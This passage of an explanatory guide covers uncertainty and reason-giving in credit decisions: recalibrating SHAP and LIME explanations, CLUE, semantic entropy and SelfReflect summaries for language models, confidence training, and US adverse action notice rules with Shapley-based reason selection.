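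The paper acknowledges that the faster version loses the conditions, such as "debt above 35% of income", and can't show what would happen if a feature changed. A more serious drawback for a lender is that two applicants with the same score would get the same weights, even if one had high debt and no late payments and the other had the reverse. This is because a Venn-Abers calibrator uses only the applicant's score, and the faster version never alters the application. The weights show how much the model depends on debt among people with similar scores, which is useful for monitoring a system. For a letter about one person's application, the original method is worth waiting a fifth of a second for.

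### Poor calibration on altered inputs

SHAP and LIME run the model on altered inputs, usually with many features changed at once. A model that gives accurate probabilities for real applicants may give very inaccurate ones for these artificial cases, and the explanation then depends on the inaccurate probabilities.

In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) replaced features with their average values and compared the model's probabilities with the actual outcomes. They measured calibration error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities match the actual frequencies. A model that gives 89% when the true frequency is 50% has an error of about 0.47.

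The table shows the highest error found across different shares of altered features for an ordinary neural network (MLP) and a more elaborate one (ResNet).

| Dataset and model | No correction | Temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, MLP | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.053 |
| Credit, ResNet | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |
| Electricity, MLP | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.016 |
| Electricity, ResNet | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.005 |

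Ordinary temperature scaling made the errors worse in all four cases because it fits the correction to unaltered inputs. To fix this, Decker and colleagues propose ReCalX, which groups altered inputs by the share of features changed, for example 0–10% and 10–20%, and fits a separate temperature for each group. When SHAP or LIME runs the model on an altered input, ReCalX applies the temperature for that input's group. In their experiments, ReCalX used 200 validation cases, with 10 altered copies of each case per group.

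Decker and colleagues also show mathematically how the errors affect the apparent importance of features across a whole dataset. The measured value of knowing a set of features is

information about the outcome − calibration error + baseline term,

where the baseline term measures how wrong the model is when every feature is altered. Suppose the baseline term is zero, card balances alone provide 0.10 units of information, and the model's calibration error when it sees only card balances is 0.15. The measured value is −0.05, so an informative feature appears to make predictions worse.

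They also prove a limit on how far poor calibration can distort an individual explanation, but it is too loose to help a lender. With 95% probability, the average squared error in the attributions is at most twice the highest calibration error plus √(8 log 20), which is about 4.9. SHAP values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their average squared error can never exceed 4, even without this limit.

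The experiments are better evidence that the correction helps. Decker and colleagues removed the three features that the explanations ranked most important from the electricity data, then retrained the model. Its loss rose by 33% when they chose the features with ReCalX and by 24% when they chose them without it, so the features chosen with ReCalX mattered more. On image models, ReCalX also made LIME and SHAP explanations less sensitive to tiny changes in the input.

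These tests don't show that a particular applicant's attribution becomes correct. The benefit also varied greatly between models, as the credit results show. Like any form of temperature scaling, ReCalX can't reverse a denial.

These results suggest that Calibrated Explanations may also have calibration errors on altered cases, because it applies a correction learned from ordinary ones. The errors are probably smaller there, because the program changes only one feature at a time and uses realistic values. In Decker and colleagues' tabular tests, the calibration error tended to grow with the share of altered features. A lender can measure this error for its own model by altering past applications in the same way and comparing the new scores with the known outcomes.

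### Finding a similar case with less uncertainty

An interval shows how uncertain the prediction is, but not which parts of the application make it uncertain. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) introduces counterfactual latent uncertainty explanation (CLUE), a method that searches for the smallest realistic change to the input that would make the model more certain.

Changing the features freely could produce an impossible applicant, such as one with a negative age. CLUE avoids this with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each case into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and rebuilds a realistic case from that code. The search has four steps:

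1. Compress the application into its latent code, z.
2. Rebuild an application x(z) from the code, and measure the model's uncertainty about it.
3. Add a penalty for how far the rebuilt application is from the original, x. The total is H(x(z)) + λ|x(z) − x|, where H is the uncertainty and λ sets the weight of the penalty.
4. Adjust the code slightly to reduce the total, and repeat until it stops falling.

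H can be the total entropy or just its aleatoric or epistemic part. The explanation is the difference between the original application and the final one.

CLUE's result may surprise an applicant who expects advice. The model could become reasonably certain by moving towards either approval or denial, and Antorán and colleagues favour neither in their main experiments. If the applicant had only average savings and income, the predicted probability of default would rise from 0.52 to 0.79, and the entropy would fall from 0.999 to 0.749 bits. CLUE could therefore return an application with average savings and income. This would correctly show that the applicant's strengths create much of the doubt, but it would be terrible advice.

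There may also be several equally good answers. Lower card balances and a clean payment record could make the model more certain of repayment, so an explanation that mentioned only savings and income would be incomplete. Antorán and colleagues address this by starting the search from slightly different codes, which can lead to different answers. A follow-up method, δ-CLUE (2021), is designed to return a set of them.

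The results also depend on the autoencoder. One that is too simple may remove unusual details when it rebuilds a case, making the case look more certain before the search begins. Antorán and colleagues found that these details appeared in the explanation even though they had little to do with the model's uncertainty. More capable autoencoders required fewer changes.

"Getting a CLUE" tests whether the CLUE method finds real sources of uncertainty, using artificial data from a generator whose uncertainty can be calculated. Each method's score, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), depends on how much uncertainty it removed and how little it changed the case. On artificial credit data, CLUE scored 0.29 for aleatoric uncertainty, against 0.50 and 0.63 for two alternatives. For epistemic uncertainty it scored 0.52, worse than the 0.45 of a method that replaces selected features with typical values.

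"Getting a CLUE" also tests whether CLUE helps people predict when a model will be certain. Participants saw one case the model was uncertain about and a similar one it was certain about, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. Each of the four versions of the test had ten participants, all graduate students in machine learning, who answered 18 questions about law school performance or reoffending.

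| Source of the certain case | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| Chosen by a person | 62.2% |
| Chosen at random | 61.7% |
| A single step that reduces uncertainty fastest | 52.8% |

This is a large difference, but the participants were technical and their task was to predict the model's uncertainty. The study doesn't show whether a loan applicant would understand the decision better.

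Antorán and colleagues suggest giving a CLUE instead of the usual explanation when the model is uncertain, because an explanation of an uncertain prediction may largely reflect chance. This makes sense for a developer deciding what data to collect. But an applicant who was denied a loan still needs the reasons, so the lender should give both those reasons and the source of the model's uncertainty.

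### Dividing the uncertainty among features

Researchers can also divide the uncertainty among the features with Shapley values, the same averaging over orders that SHAP uses for the score. The difference lies in the value function, which gives a number to each set of known features. One choice is the entropy of the model's prediction when it knows only the features in the set S:

v(S) = H(Y | x_S).

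Each feature's share is the average change in entropy when that feature is added. The shares add up to the entropy with every feature known minus the entropy with none known.

In a small example, ten of the applicant's features count against the loan, and two, savings and steady income, count in favour. No other features contribute to the score.

| Features known | Probability of default | Entropy in bits |
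|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.938 |
| The ten against the loan | 0.79 | 0.749 |
| Savings and steady income | 0.14 | 0.583 |
| All twelve | 0.52 | 0.999 |

The ten features lower the entropy by 0.189 when they enter first and raise it by 0.416 when they enter second, so their share is the average, +0.114. The share of savings and steady income is the average of −0.355 and +0.250, or −0.053. The two shares sum to +0.061, the total change in entropy from 0.938 to 0.999.

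The model is uncertain because the strengths and weaknesses in the application conflict. Either group alone would make the model more certain than it was at the start. No pair of separate numbers can show this conflict, so a reader would wrongly conclude from these shares that the weaknesses cause the uncertainty and the strengths reduce it. CLUE's answer, that average savings and income would make the model more certain, is also correct but seems to support the opposite conclusion. The lender would do better to write that the strengths and weaknesses nearly cancelled out.

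Attributions for epistemic uncertainty may be more useful to the lender itself. If most of that uncertainty comes from credit history, the lender may have data on too few past borrowers with short histories and can collect more.

### Testing whether the uncertainty appears in the right features

*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, March 2026) compared methods that attribute uncertainty to features. It used wine quality data and images of handwritten digits.

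All the methods used a technique from Bley and colleagues. It runs the same case through many slightly different versions of a network, explains each prediction, and measures how much each feature's contribution varies. If debt contributes +0.10 in some versions and +0.40 in others, while late payment always contributes about +0.35, the technique attributes more of the uncertainty to debt than to late payment. Schiller and colleagues created the versions by randomly switching off units in the network (Monte Carlo dropout) or connections (Monte Carlo dropconnect).

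This approach can mislead when features are correlated. Suppose the versions differ in how much they attribute to income and to debt-to-income ratio, so that when one contribution rises, the other falls by the same amount. Each contribution has a variance of 0.01, and their covariance is −0.01. The variance of their sum is 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.02 = 0, so together they add no uncertainty to the prediction. But the technique keeps only the two variances, so it would list both features as sources of uncertainty.

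Schiller and colleagues tested whether the attributions were correct by replacing the features that had the largest shares of uncertainty and measuring whether the model's uncertainty fell. They also checked whether repeated runs gave the same attributions, whether small changes in the input changed the attributions only slightly, and whether the attributions focused on a few features.

They added a property called conveyance. The test increases the epistemic uncertainty in a controlled way and checks whether the increase shows up in the feature attributions. A lender could run a similar test by removing most borrowers with short credit histories from the training data, retraining the model, and scoring an applicant with a short history. The explanation method should then attribute a larger share of the uncertainty to credit history than before. A method that still attributes the uncertainty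 to savings would mislead the lender about which data to collect.

Gradient-based methods, which measure how steeply the output changes with each feature, consistently did better on conveyance and repeatability than methods that alter the input. Dropconnect did better than dropout on most of the eight metrics. Part of the gradient methods' advantage may come from the underlying technique, which is valid only for explanation methods without random sampling. Schiller and colleagues note that it fails for LIME and sampling-based versions of SHAP because it counts noise in the explanation as uncertainty in the prediction.

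Agreement between methods was low, and Schiller and colleagues conclude that no single metric is enough. They also tested only one tabular dataset and one simple image dataset. A lender that wants to attribute uncertainty to features should therefore test a method on its intended use, such as finding gaps in the lender's data, before relying on the method's overall score.

### Uncertain measurements

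Sometimes the uncertainty is in the application itself. The applicant's income may be an estimate, or the credit bureau's record of debt may be six months old. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) compares two ways of handling this in a feature attribution. The first shows the uncertainty, for example by giving steady income a contribution of −0.52 with a range from −0.70 to −0.30. The second suppresses it by penalising attributions to uncertain inputs, which shifts some of their weight to features measured more reliably.

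A range gives the reader more to interpret, and people may misread or ignore it, as some did in the nurse scheduling and blood cell studies. A suppressed attribution is simpler, but it can be unfaithful. Suppose income actually contributed −0.52 to the model's output, but the penalty changes this to −0.30 and moves the other −0.22 to savings. The total stays the same, but the applicant gets a false account of how the model used the two features. The lender could avoid this by applying the penalty during training, so that the model itself relies less on uncertain inputs.

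Wang, Zhang and Lim tested both approaches with simulations, interviews and a quantitative user study. They found benefits from moderate suppression and raised concerns about showing people the uncertainty of attributions. This is a reason to keep intervals for individual reasons out of an applicant's letter, but it doesn't justify hiding an uncertain income figure. The applicant may be able to correct that figure, but only if the lender mentions it.

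### A report for the applicant

The lender's short report should give the prediction's interval, 0.44 to 0.57, because it includes the threshold and so shows that the decision was close. The report should describe the figures as estimates, since the interval isn't guaranteed to contain the applicant's true risk. The intervals for individual reasons can stay in the lender's records.

If debt and recent credit applications switch order when the model is retrained, the report should mark them as tied. It should also mention savings and steady income.

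The lender can find out what would settle the case by changing one item at a time and calibrating the new score. Suppose that without the late payment, the interval would be 0.35 to 0.48, entirely below the threshold. Proof that the late payment was recorded in error would then be enough for approval. The lender should promise this only if it is willing to honour it.

The report could read:

> We declined your application, but the decision was close. Our estimates of your risk of default range from 44% to 57%, and we decline loans above 50%. High card balances, a late payment and a short credit history counted most against you, followed by high debt and recent credit applications, which counted equally. Your savings and steady income counted in your favour. If you can show that the late payment is an error, we will approve the loan.

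## Getting a language model to say what it is unsure about

The lender can report how close the credit model's decision was because the model outputs a probability and there are only two outcomes. A language model writes text instead, and one question can have many possible answers. Suppose the lender asks a language model for the yearly income of an applicant who wrote only "income: 4,000" on the application form. The answer is 48,000 if the figure is monthly, 16,000 if it is quarterly and 4,000 if it is yearly.

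### Three ways to report an uncertain answer

| Output | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a percentage | "48,000 (60%)" | The other possible answers and the reason for the doubt |
| Answer with a hedging word | "Probably 48,000" | The same, and how probable the answer is |
| Summary of the possible answers | "48,000 if the figure is monthly (60%), 16,000 if it is quarterly (30%) or 4,000 if it is yearly (10%)" | How often the model's answers are correct |

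A lender that sees only "48,000 (60%)" doesn't know that the model gives most of the remaining 40% to an income one-third as large, which could reverse the decision. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) argue for the summary in *SelfReflect*, a study mostly by researchers at Apple, because it covers the whole range of answers a model might give. But a language model can easily invent the options and percentages in such a summary. To check them, the lender has to find out which answers the model actually gives.

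### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

The answer distribution is the probability of each answer the model could give to a question. The lender can estimate it as follows:

1. Ask the same question many times in separate conversations, with the program picking each token at random according to its probability.
2. Put answers with the same meaning into one group, so that "48,000 a year" and "forty-eight thousand per year" count as one answer.
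3. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares, which researchers call semantic entropy.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 for the second step. The test groups two answers together if each implies the other, as "10 cents" and "$0.10" do. It would separate "48,000 before tax" from "48,000", because the first implies the second but not the reverse, even if the lender doesn't care about the difference. Another language model can also do the grouping.

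Suppose six of ten samples give 48,000, three give 16,000 and one gives 4,000. The semantic entropy is

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 = 1.30 bits.

With three groups, the entropy can be at most 1.58 bits. If the program skipped the grouping and all ten answers were worded differently, the entropy would be 3.32 bits, most of it due to phrasing.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate. The standard error of the 60% is about 15 percentage points, and an answer with a 10% probability has a 35% chance of not appearing. With 50 samples, that chance falls to 0.5%. The lender should also keep the groups and their shares, because 1.30 bits doesn't show what the three answers were.

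### An unclear question or a missing fact

The question about income is ambiguous, but a model's answers can split the same way on a question with one correct answer. If a model is asked ten times who the first prime minister of Australia was, it might answer Barton six times, Deakin three times and Fisher once. The entropy is again 1.30 bits, but this time the cause is that the model doesn't reliably produce the correct answer, Edmund Barton.

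The lender can separate ambiguity in the question from the model's unreliability by adding each possible reading to the question and sampling again. If "4,000 a month" gives 48,000 every time, and the other two readings also give one answer each, all 1.30 bits of uncertainty came from the ambiguity. If an average of 0.30 bits remained after the clarification, weighted by the probability of each reading, ambiguity would account for 1.00 bit and the model's unreliability for 0.30. This works only if the lender has thought of all the plausible readings.

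When the system is missing a fact, it should look it up or decline to answer, since the person asking presumably doesn't know it either. When a question is ambiguous, it can ask the user what they meant, but only if the user is likely to know and the answer would change what happens next. If the lender would deny the loan at all three incomes, asking wastes the applicant's time. But suppose it would approve at 48,000 and deny at the other two, a wrong decision costs 100, and asking costs 5. If the 60% is accurate, acting on the most probable reading has an expected cost of 0.4 × 100 = 40, so the lender should ask, "Is this your income per month, per quarter or per year?" At these costs, it should ask whenever the chance of a wrong decision is above 5%.

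### Testing a summary with hidden words

A good summary of the samples should be as informative about the model's next answer as the samples themselves. Kirchhof and colleagues define this as

I(samples; next answer) = I(summary; next answer),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They prove that, under mild conditions, this is the same as requiring that the summary and the samples lead to identical predictions for any hidden word in the next answer. Their SelfReflect score measures how far a summary falls short of this:

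1. Sample 50 answers to a question, and get the summary to be tested.
2. Sample another answer and hide one word, as in "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901."
3. Give a second language model the summary, and record its probabilities for the hidden word.
4. Give it the 50 answers instead, and record its probabilities again.
5. Measure how much probability would have to move between words to make the two predictions the same.
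6. Repeat this for every hidden word (except very common ones) in 50 new answers and for 1,000 questions per dataset, then average the results. Lower scores are better.

In the paper's illustration, the summary leads to probabilities of 0.70 for "Barton" and 0.28 for "Deakin", compared with 0.78 and 0.18 from the samples. About 0.10 of the probability would have to move for the two distributions to match. Deakin's first name was Alfred, but if the model's answers include "Edmund Deakin", a faithful summary has to include that mistake.

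The score ignores length, so a summary that pasted in all 50 answers would probably score extremely well. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore recommend reporting summary length alongside the score. They also flatten the predicted probabilities to reduce problems with synonyms, and acknowledge that the scores mean little without a baseline.

### Whether the score agrees with people

Kirchhof and colleagues first tested the SelfReflect score on pairs of summaries whose quality they knew. It ranked good summaries above factually altered ones in 98.8% of pairs, compared with 98.3% when a language model was asked to rate the summaries. When the worse summary was accurate but left out some answers or details, SelfReflect ranked the better summary higher in 93.2% of pairs. The language model's ratings did so in 47.3%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

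SelfReflect was also tested on multiple-choice questions, where the correct ranking of the summaries can be calculated exactly. On individual questions, its rank correlation with the correct ranking was 0.65, compared with 0.76 for direct ratings. Averaged over the whole dataset, both methods ranked the types of summary perfectly. SelfReflect is therefore better for comparing types of summary than for judging a single summary.

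In the human study, people saw ten sampled answers to a trivia question and two summaries, and chose the summary that better described the answers. Five people judged each pair of summaries, across 200 questions. Kirchhof and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.69 between SelfReflect and the majority, close to the 0.72 between individual people.

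Agreement was much lower when people compared a plain answer with a summary written after a chain of thought. Alpha was 0.33 for SelfReflect and 0.45 between people. The low agreement matters because the main experiment makes the same comparison.

### Results for 20 models

The main experiment tested 20 models on 3,000 factual questions from three datasets. Kirchhof and colleagues compared the plain answer with four kinds of summary. In two of them, the model wrote the summary either directly or after a chain of thought about the possible answers. In the other two, the program sampled 10 or 20 answers and gave them back to the model to summarise. The table shows six of the models, with scores multiplied by 1,000.

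| Model | Plain answer | Prompted summary | Summary after chain of thought | Summary of 10 samples | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |
| Qwen3 8B with reasoning | 103 | – | 104 | 90 | 89 |

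Prompted summaries and chain of thought beat the plain answer for only a few models, by at most 2 points, and often did worse, by up to 20 points for the Gemma models. Summarising 20 samples beat the plain answer for every model except the smallest, by 4 to 14 points. For Qwen2.5 72B, these summaries scored slightly better than ones people wrote from the model's answers (88 against 90 on the same questions).

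The plain answer is a stronger baseline than it may seem, because Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time on half of the questions. For those questions, the plain answer is already the best summary, and adding alternatives that the model never gives makes it worse.

When Qwen2.5 72B's sampled answers to a question agreed, 67% of its chain-of-thought summaries still offered several options, compared with 85% when the answers differed. Kirchhof and colleagues describe the summaries as nearly independent of the model's actual uncertainty. That is a little too strong given the gap between the two figures, but a reader who sees several options still learns little about whether the model's answers vary.

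The extra options were still of some use. The chain-of-thought summaries included the correct answer for 74.1% of the questions, compared with 71.3% for plain answers and 76.0% for summaries of samples. A list can therefore be more helpful than a single answer even if it misdescribes the model that wrote it.

Across the 16 models without built-in reasoning, a plain answer took 1.6 seconds on average, a summary of 10 samples took 3.7 seconds and a summary of 20 took 4.5 seconds. The computation may grow by more than the waiting time because a program can draw the samples in parallel. Going from 10 samples to 20 usually improved the score by only about 1 point, so 10 may be enough for everyday use, though they can miss rare answers.

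Kirchhof and colleagues also tried to avoid this by training Qwen3 8B on 10,000 summaries of samples. Its scores improved on the training questions but not on new ones, which suggests it had memorised particular summaries.

All 20 models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better without sampling. The lender can test its own model by comparing the model's unaided summaries with its sampled answers.

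### Matching the model's answers or matching the facts

A summary of samples can accurately describe the model's answers and still mislead the lender about the applicant's income. Suppose the lender tests its model on 100 old forms with known incomes. For each form, the model gives its most common answer in about 90% of samples, but only 60 of these 100 answers are correct, because the model tends to treat quarterly figures as monthly. A stated confidence of 90% would reflect how consistently the model answers, but a calibrated confidence would be 60%, because that is how often its most common answer is correct.

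The error can also go the other way. Another model might give its main answer in only 60% of samples and make various careless mistakes in the rest, but its main answer could still be correct for 95 of the 100 forms. Reporting 60% would then make its main answers look much less reliable than they are.

Liang and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a mathematics question to which a very small language model gave the same wrong answer each time. The semantic entropy was low, and more samples would not have revealed the mistake, although the model's internal signals resembled those associated with uncertainty.

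SelfReflect measures only how well a summary matches the model's own answers. Kirchhof and colleagues chose this and expect the answers to become a better guide to the facts as models improve. Until then, the lender needs two figures: "The model gave 48,000 in nine of ten runs. When its answers were this consistent on past forms, they were correct 60% of the time." Calculating the second figure requires past forms with known incomes.

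### Training a model to state its confidence

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (April 2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to report confidence that matches their accuracy. They compared two signals: a confidence score after the final answer, and a marker that the model inserts in its reasoning when a step seems unreliable.

For the score, the reward depends on the stated confidence p. It is 2p − p² if the answer is correct and −p² if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability q of being correct, the expected reward is

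q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²,

which is highest when p = q. With a 60% chance of being correct, for example, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, stating 90% earns 0.27 and stating 100% earns 0.20. The model can't do better by exaggerating its confidence.

Guo and colleagues compared this training with other methods on factual questions. The supervised training in the table taught the model to copy target confidence scores.

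| Method | Answers that exactly match the reference | Expected calibration error | Wrong answers with stated confidence above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is correct | 24.4% | 0.340 | 39.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 24.5% | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| Supervised training | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

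These are large improvements, but a model that is usually wrong could get similar figures by stating the same low confidence every time. The Brier score can detect this. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. In a separate evaluation where 35.8% of the trained model's answers were correct, always stating 35.8% would have given a Brier score of 0.230. The trained model scored 0.166, so its confidence helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

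For the marker, the rewards were:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If the marker doesn't change the answer, the expected reward is 3.5q with it and 5q − 2(1 − q) = 7q − 2 without it. The model gets a higher expected reward by inserting the marker when q, its chance of being correct, is below 57%. Different rewards would move this cut-off, so a developer who wants warnings at higher confidence could increase the penalty for unmarked mistakes.

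After training, the marker appeared with 58.7% of wrong answers, up from 38.0%, so about four in ten wrong answers still came without it. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, probably because the model completed the required final answer line 99.9% of the time, up from 58.9%, rather than because it had become better at answering the questions. Among completed answers, accuracy was roughly 30% before training and 29% after it.

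The marker is useful because it appears while the model is still reasoning, when a program can look up the doubtful fact. A confidence score comes too late to identify the weak step, but it was better for deciding which questions needed a search. With the score, the system searched for 48.1% of questions and gave exactly correct answers to 41.6%. With the marker, it searched for 61.4% and answered 40.9% exactly. The untrained model searched for every question and answered only 28.4% exactly, although part of this difference may come from the training itself.

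Guo and colleagues also found that training the model to state a score barely changed its internal representations, which suggests that the model already had some information about whether its answers were correct. This doesn't conflict with the failed training in *SelfReflect*, because learning to list every answer a model might give is a different task from learning to state one probability of being correct.

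The lender couldn't tell from either signal that 4,000 might be a quarterly figure. The experiments used only factual questions with recorded answers, so they don't show how the training handles ambiguity. If the answer key always treated such figures as monthly, the model could learn to state high confidence in that reading and never mention the others.

### Naming the evidence that conflicts

A language model may also be uncertain because the documents it reads conflict. Suppose an applicant says they have a permanent job, and the employer's letter confirms this, but a payslip shows a contract end date in March. The lender can't locate the problem from "55% confident", but would know to call the employer if the model reported that the letter and the payslip conflict about the contract.

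Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, introduce a method that writes explanations of this second kind. They call it CLUE, for Conflict- and Agreement-aware Language-model Uncertainty Explanations. It has no connection with the CLUE of Antorán and colleagues, which searches for changes to an input that would make a model more certain. The newer method leaves the input alone and explains the uncertainty in words:

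1. Give the model a claim and two pieces of evidence, and read its probabilities for "supports", "refutes" and "neutral". Their entropy measures its uncertainty.
2. Find the attention head that matters most to the verdict. An attention head is a part of the network that passes information between words. Use its strongest connections to pair phrases from the claim and the two pieces of evidence.
3. Have a language model label each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o for this.
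4. Put the three most important pairs into a prompt, and have the original model give its verdict and explain how they affect its certainty.

A second version also greatly reduces the model's attention to other words while it writes. Both versions need access to the model's internal signals, so a lender could use them with an open-weight model but not with one available only through a company's website.

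To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues adapted the intervention test. They inserted a random adjective or adverb, measured how much the entropy changed, and checked whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. Across three models and two fact-checking datasets, the correlation between mentions and entropy changes ranged from −0.13 to −0.03 when they simply asked the model to explain its uncertainty. It ranged from 0.01 to 0.09 with the first version of CLUE and from 0.02 to 0.10 with the second.

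CLUE did better than ordinary prompting in every case, but even a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how much the entropy changed. The explanations also matched the selected pairs poorly. Depending on the model, dataset and version, they mentioned between 8% and 44% of the pairs in the prompt, and between 20% and 83% of the pairs they mentioned weren't in the prompt.

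In the human evaluation, 12 people ranked three explanations of each of 40 claims: one from ordinary prompting and one from each version of CLUE. The published figures appear to combine the two CLUE versions. If so, random rankings would put CLUE first 67% of the time. It came first 67.8% of the time for overall quality, which would be no better than chance, and 73.0% of the time for helpfulness, which would be only slightly better. Sun and colleagues also report that each version ranked above ordinary prompting, but agreement among the raters was moderate to low.

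CLUE covers only uncertainty that comes from agreement or conflict in the evidence. It would not help if neither document mentioned the contract, or if the model didn't understand the employment terms.

The insertion test also checks random words rather than the conflict that the explanation names. The lender can test that conflict by removing the payslip and running the model again. If the conflict between the letter and the payslip caused the uncertainty, the entropy should fall. It should also fall if the lender instead corrects the payslip's date to match the letter. If neither change has much effect, the model's uncertainty has another source, though the documents still disagree and the lender should still call the employer.

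## Writing the reasons the law requires: credit denials

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns down an applicant to state the "principal reasons" for the denial, or at least to tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Lenders call the letter that does this an adverse action notice. Shanklin and colleagues explain that the requirement dates from 1976 and has two main purposes. It is meant to discourage discrimination by making creditors explain their decisions, and to help applicants see where they fell short and correct any errors.

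### What counts as a principal reason

Regulation B puts the Act into practice, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* contains these rules:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
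- The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
- The lender must give the actual reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with "age of automobile".

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select the principal reasons from a scoring system, but it doesn't specify how much a factor must contribute to be one. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants whose total scores were at or slightly above the passing minimum, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

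Lenders that use a credit score from an outside agency may also have to disclose the main factors that lowered it. Those factors don't count as the lender's own reasons for the denial.

### The withdrawn circulars

Two CFPB circulars formerly explained how these rules apply to complex models. Circular 2022-03 stated that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to these models. As the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises the rule, a creditor can't excuse missing reasons by saying its technology is too complicated to understand. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that creditors can't rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms if the reasons on it don't specifically and accurately describe the decision.

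The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) also covers dozens of other documents and describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The bureau also announced that it would limit its enforcement to what the law requires.

The duty to give accurate reasons remains, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B rather than from the circulars. Regulation B changed on July 21, 2026. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the new rule removes the "effects test" (disparate impact), among other changes. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule leaves the notice requirements in place.

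A lender that uses a language model to decide credit applications therefore still needs accurate reasons for its denials. It can't assume the model's own explanation is accurate, since such explanations often omit what changed the model's answer.

### Selecting reasons with baseline Shapley

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe a procedure developed at the bank Wells Fargo. It works as follows:

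1. Choose a reference applicant, which is a set of feature values that the model would approve.
2. Start with the reference applicant's values and switch them to the denied applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the log-odds. Average each feature's change over every possible order. The result is its baseline Shapley contribution.
3. Group closely related features, and repeat the calculation with each group switching as a unit.
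4. Rank the groups by their contributions.
5. List the top few as the principal reasons.

Suppose the loan applicant differs from the reference only in card balances and a late payment. The log-odds of default are −0.50 for the reference, −0.20 with the applicant's card balances alone, −0.15 with the late payment alone and +0.35 with both. Averaged over the two orders in which these changes can be made, card balances contribute 0.40 and the late payment contributes 0.45, which add up to the full difference of 0.85.

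This method uses one reference and runs the model on every combination of features, so it gives the same contributions every time, unlike SHAP with a random background sample. Nair and colleagues consider the calculation practical for up to about 20 features.

Grouping related features prevents some impossible combinations. If the program switches them separately, it may create an applicant with no accounts 30 days late but two accounts 60 days late. The model's score for such an applicant means very little. Grouping also keeps one problem from being split into several small contributions.

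Nair and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated credit card data with ten features, which they combined into five groups. One applicant had a 0.294 probability of default, just above the threshold of 0.25. Length of credit history added 1.93 to the log-odds of default, and recent credit inquiries added 1.17. Balances and credit use together added only 0.14, and late payments added nothing. The notice would list credit history and inquiries as the main reasons.

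The reference in this example was a very safe applicant with a 0.016 probability of default. The contributions add up to the whole gap between the two applicants, 3.24 in log-odds, which is almost 15 times the 0.22 by which the denied applicant missed the threshold. Reducing the inquiries alone would probably have led to approval, but the applicant couldn't tell this from the notice.

The type of model also matters near the threshold. Nair and colleagues recommend models whose scores change smoothly, because a decision tree can give two almost identical applicants very different scores if they fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, a difference that no list of reasons can justify.

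### How the reference changes the main reason

When the lender compares the loan applicant with an average borrower, high card balances are the largest reason for denial. If the lender instead compares the applicant with a borrower whose balances are equally high, the balances contribute nothing to the difference between the two, and the late payment could become the main reason.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often this happens in simulated credit records. They compared each declined applicant with 50 people who had barely passed, and averaged the contributions. They chose the 50 either at random or by similarity to the applicant, measured by how often the model's trees sorted both into the same final group.

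Switching from random to similar references changed the main reason for 32% of declined applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less. With the same references, the model and the true risk formula behind the simulation gave the same main reason for 93.2% of applicants.

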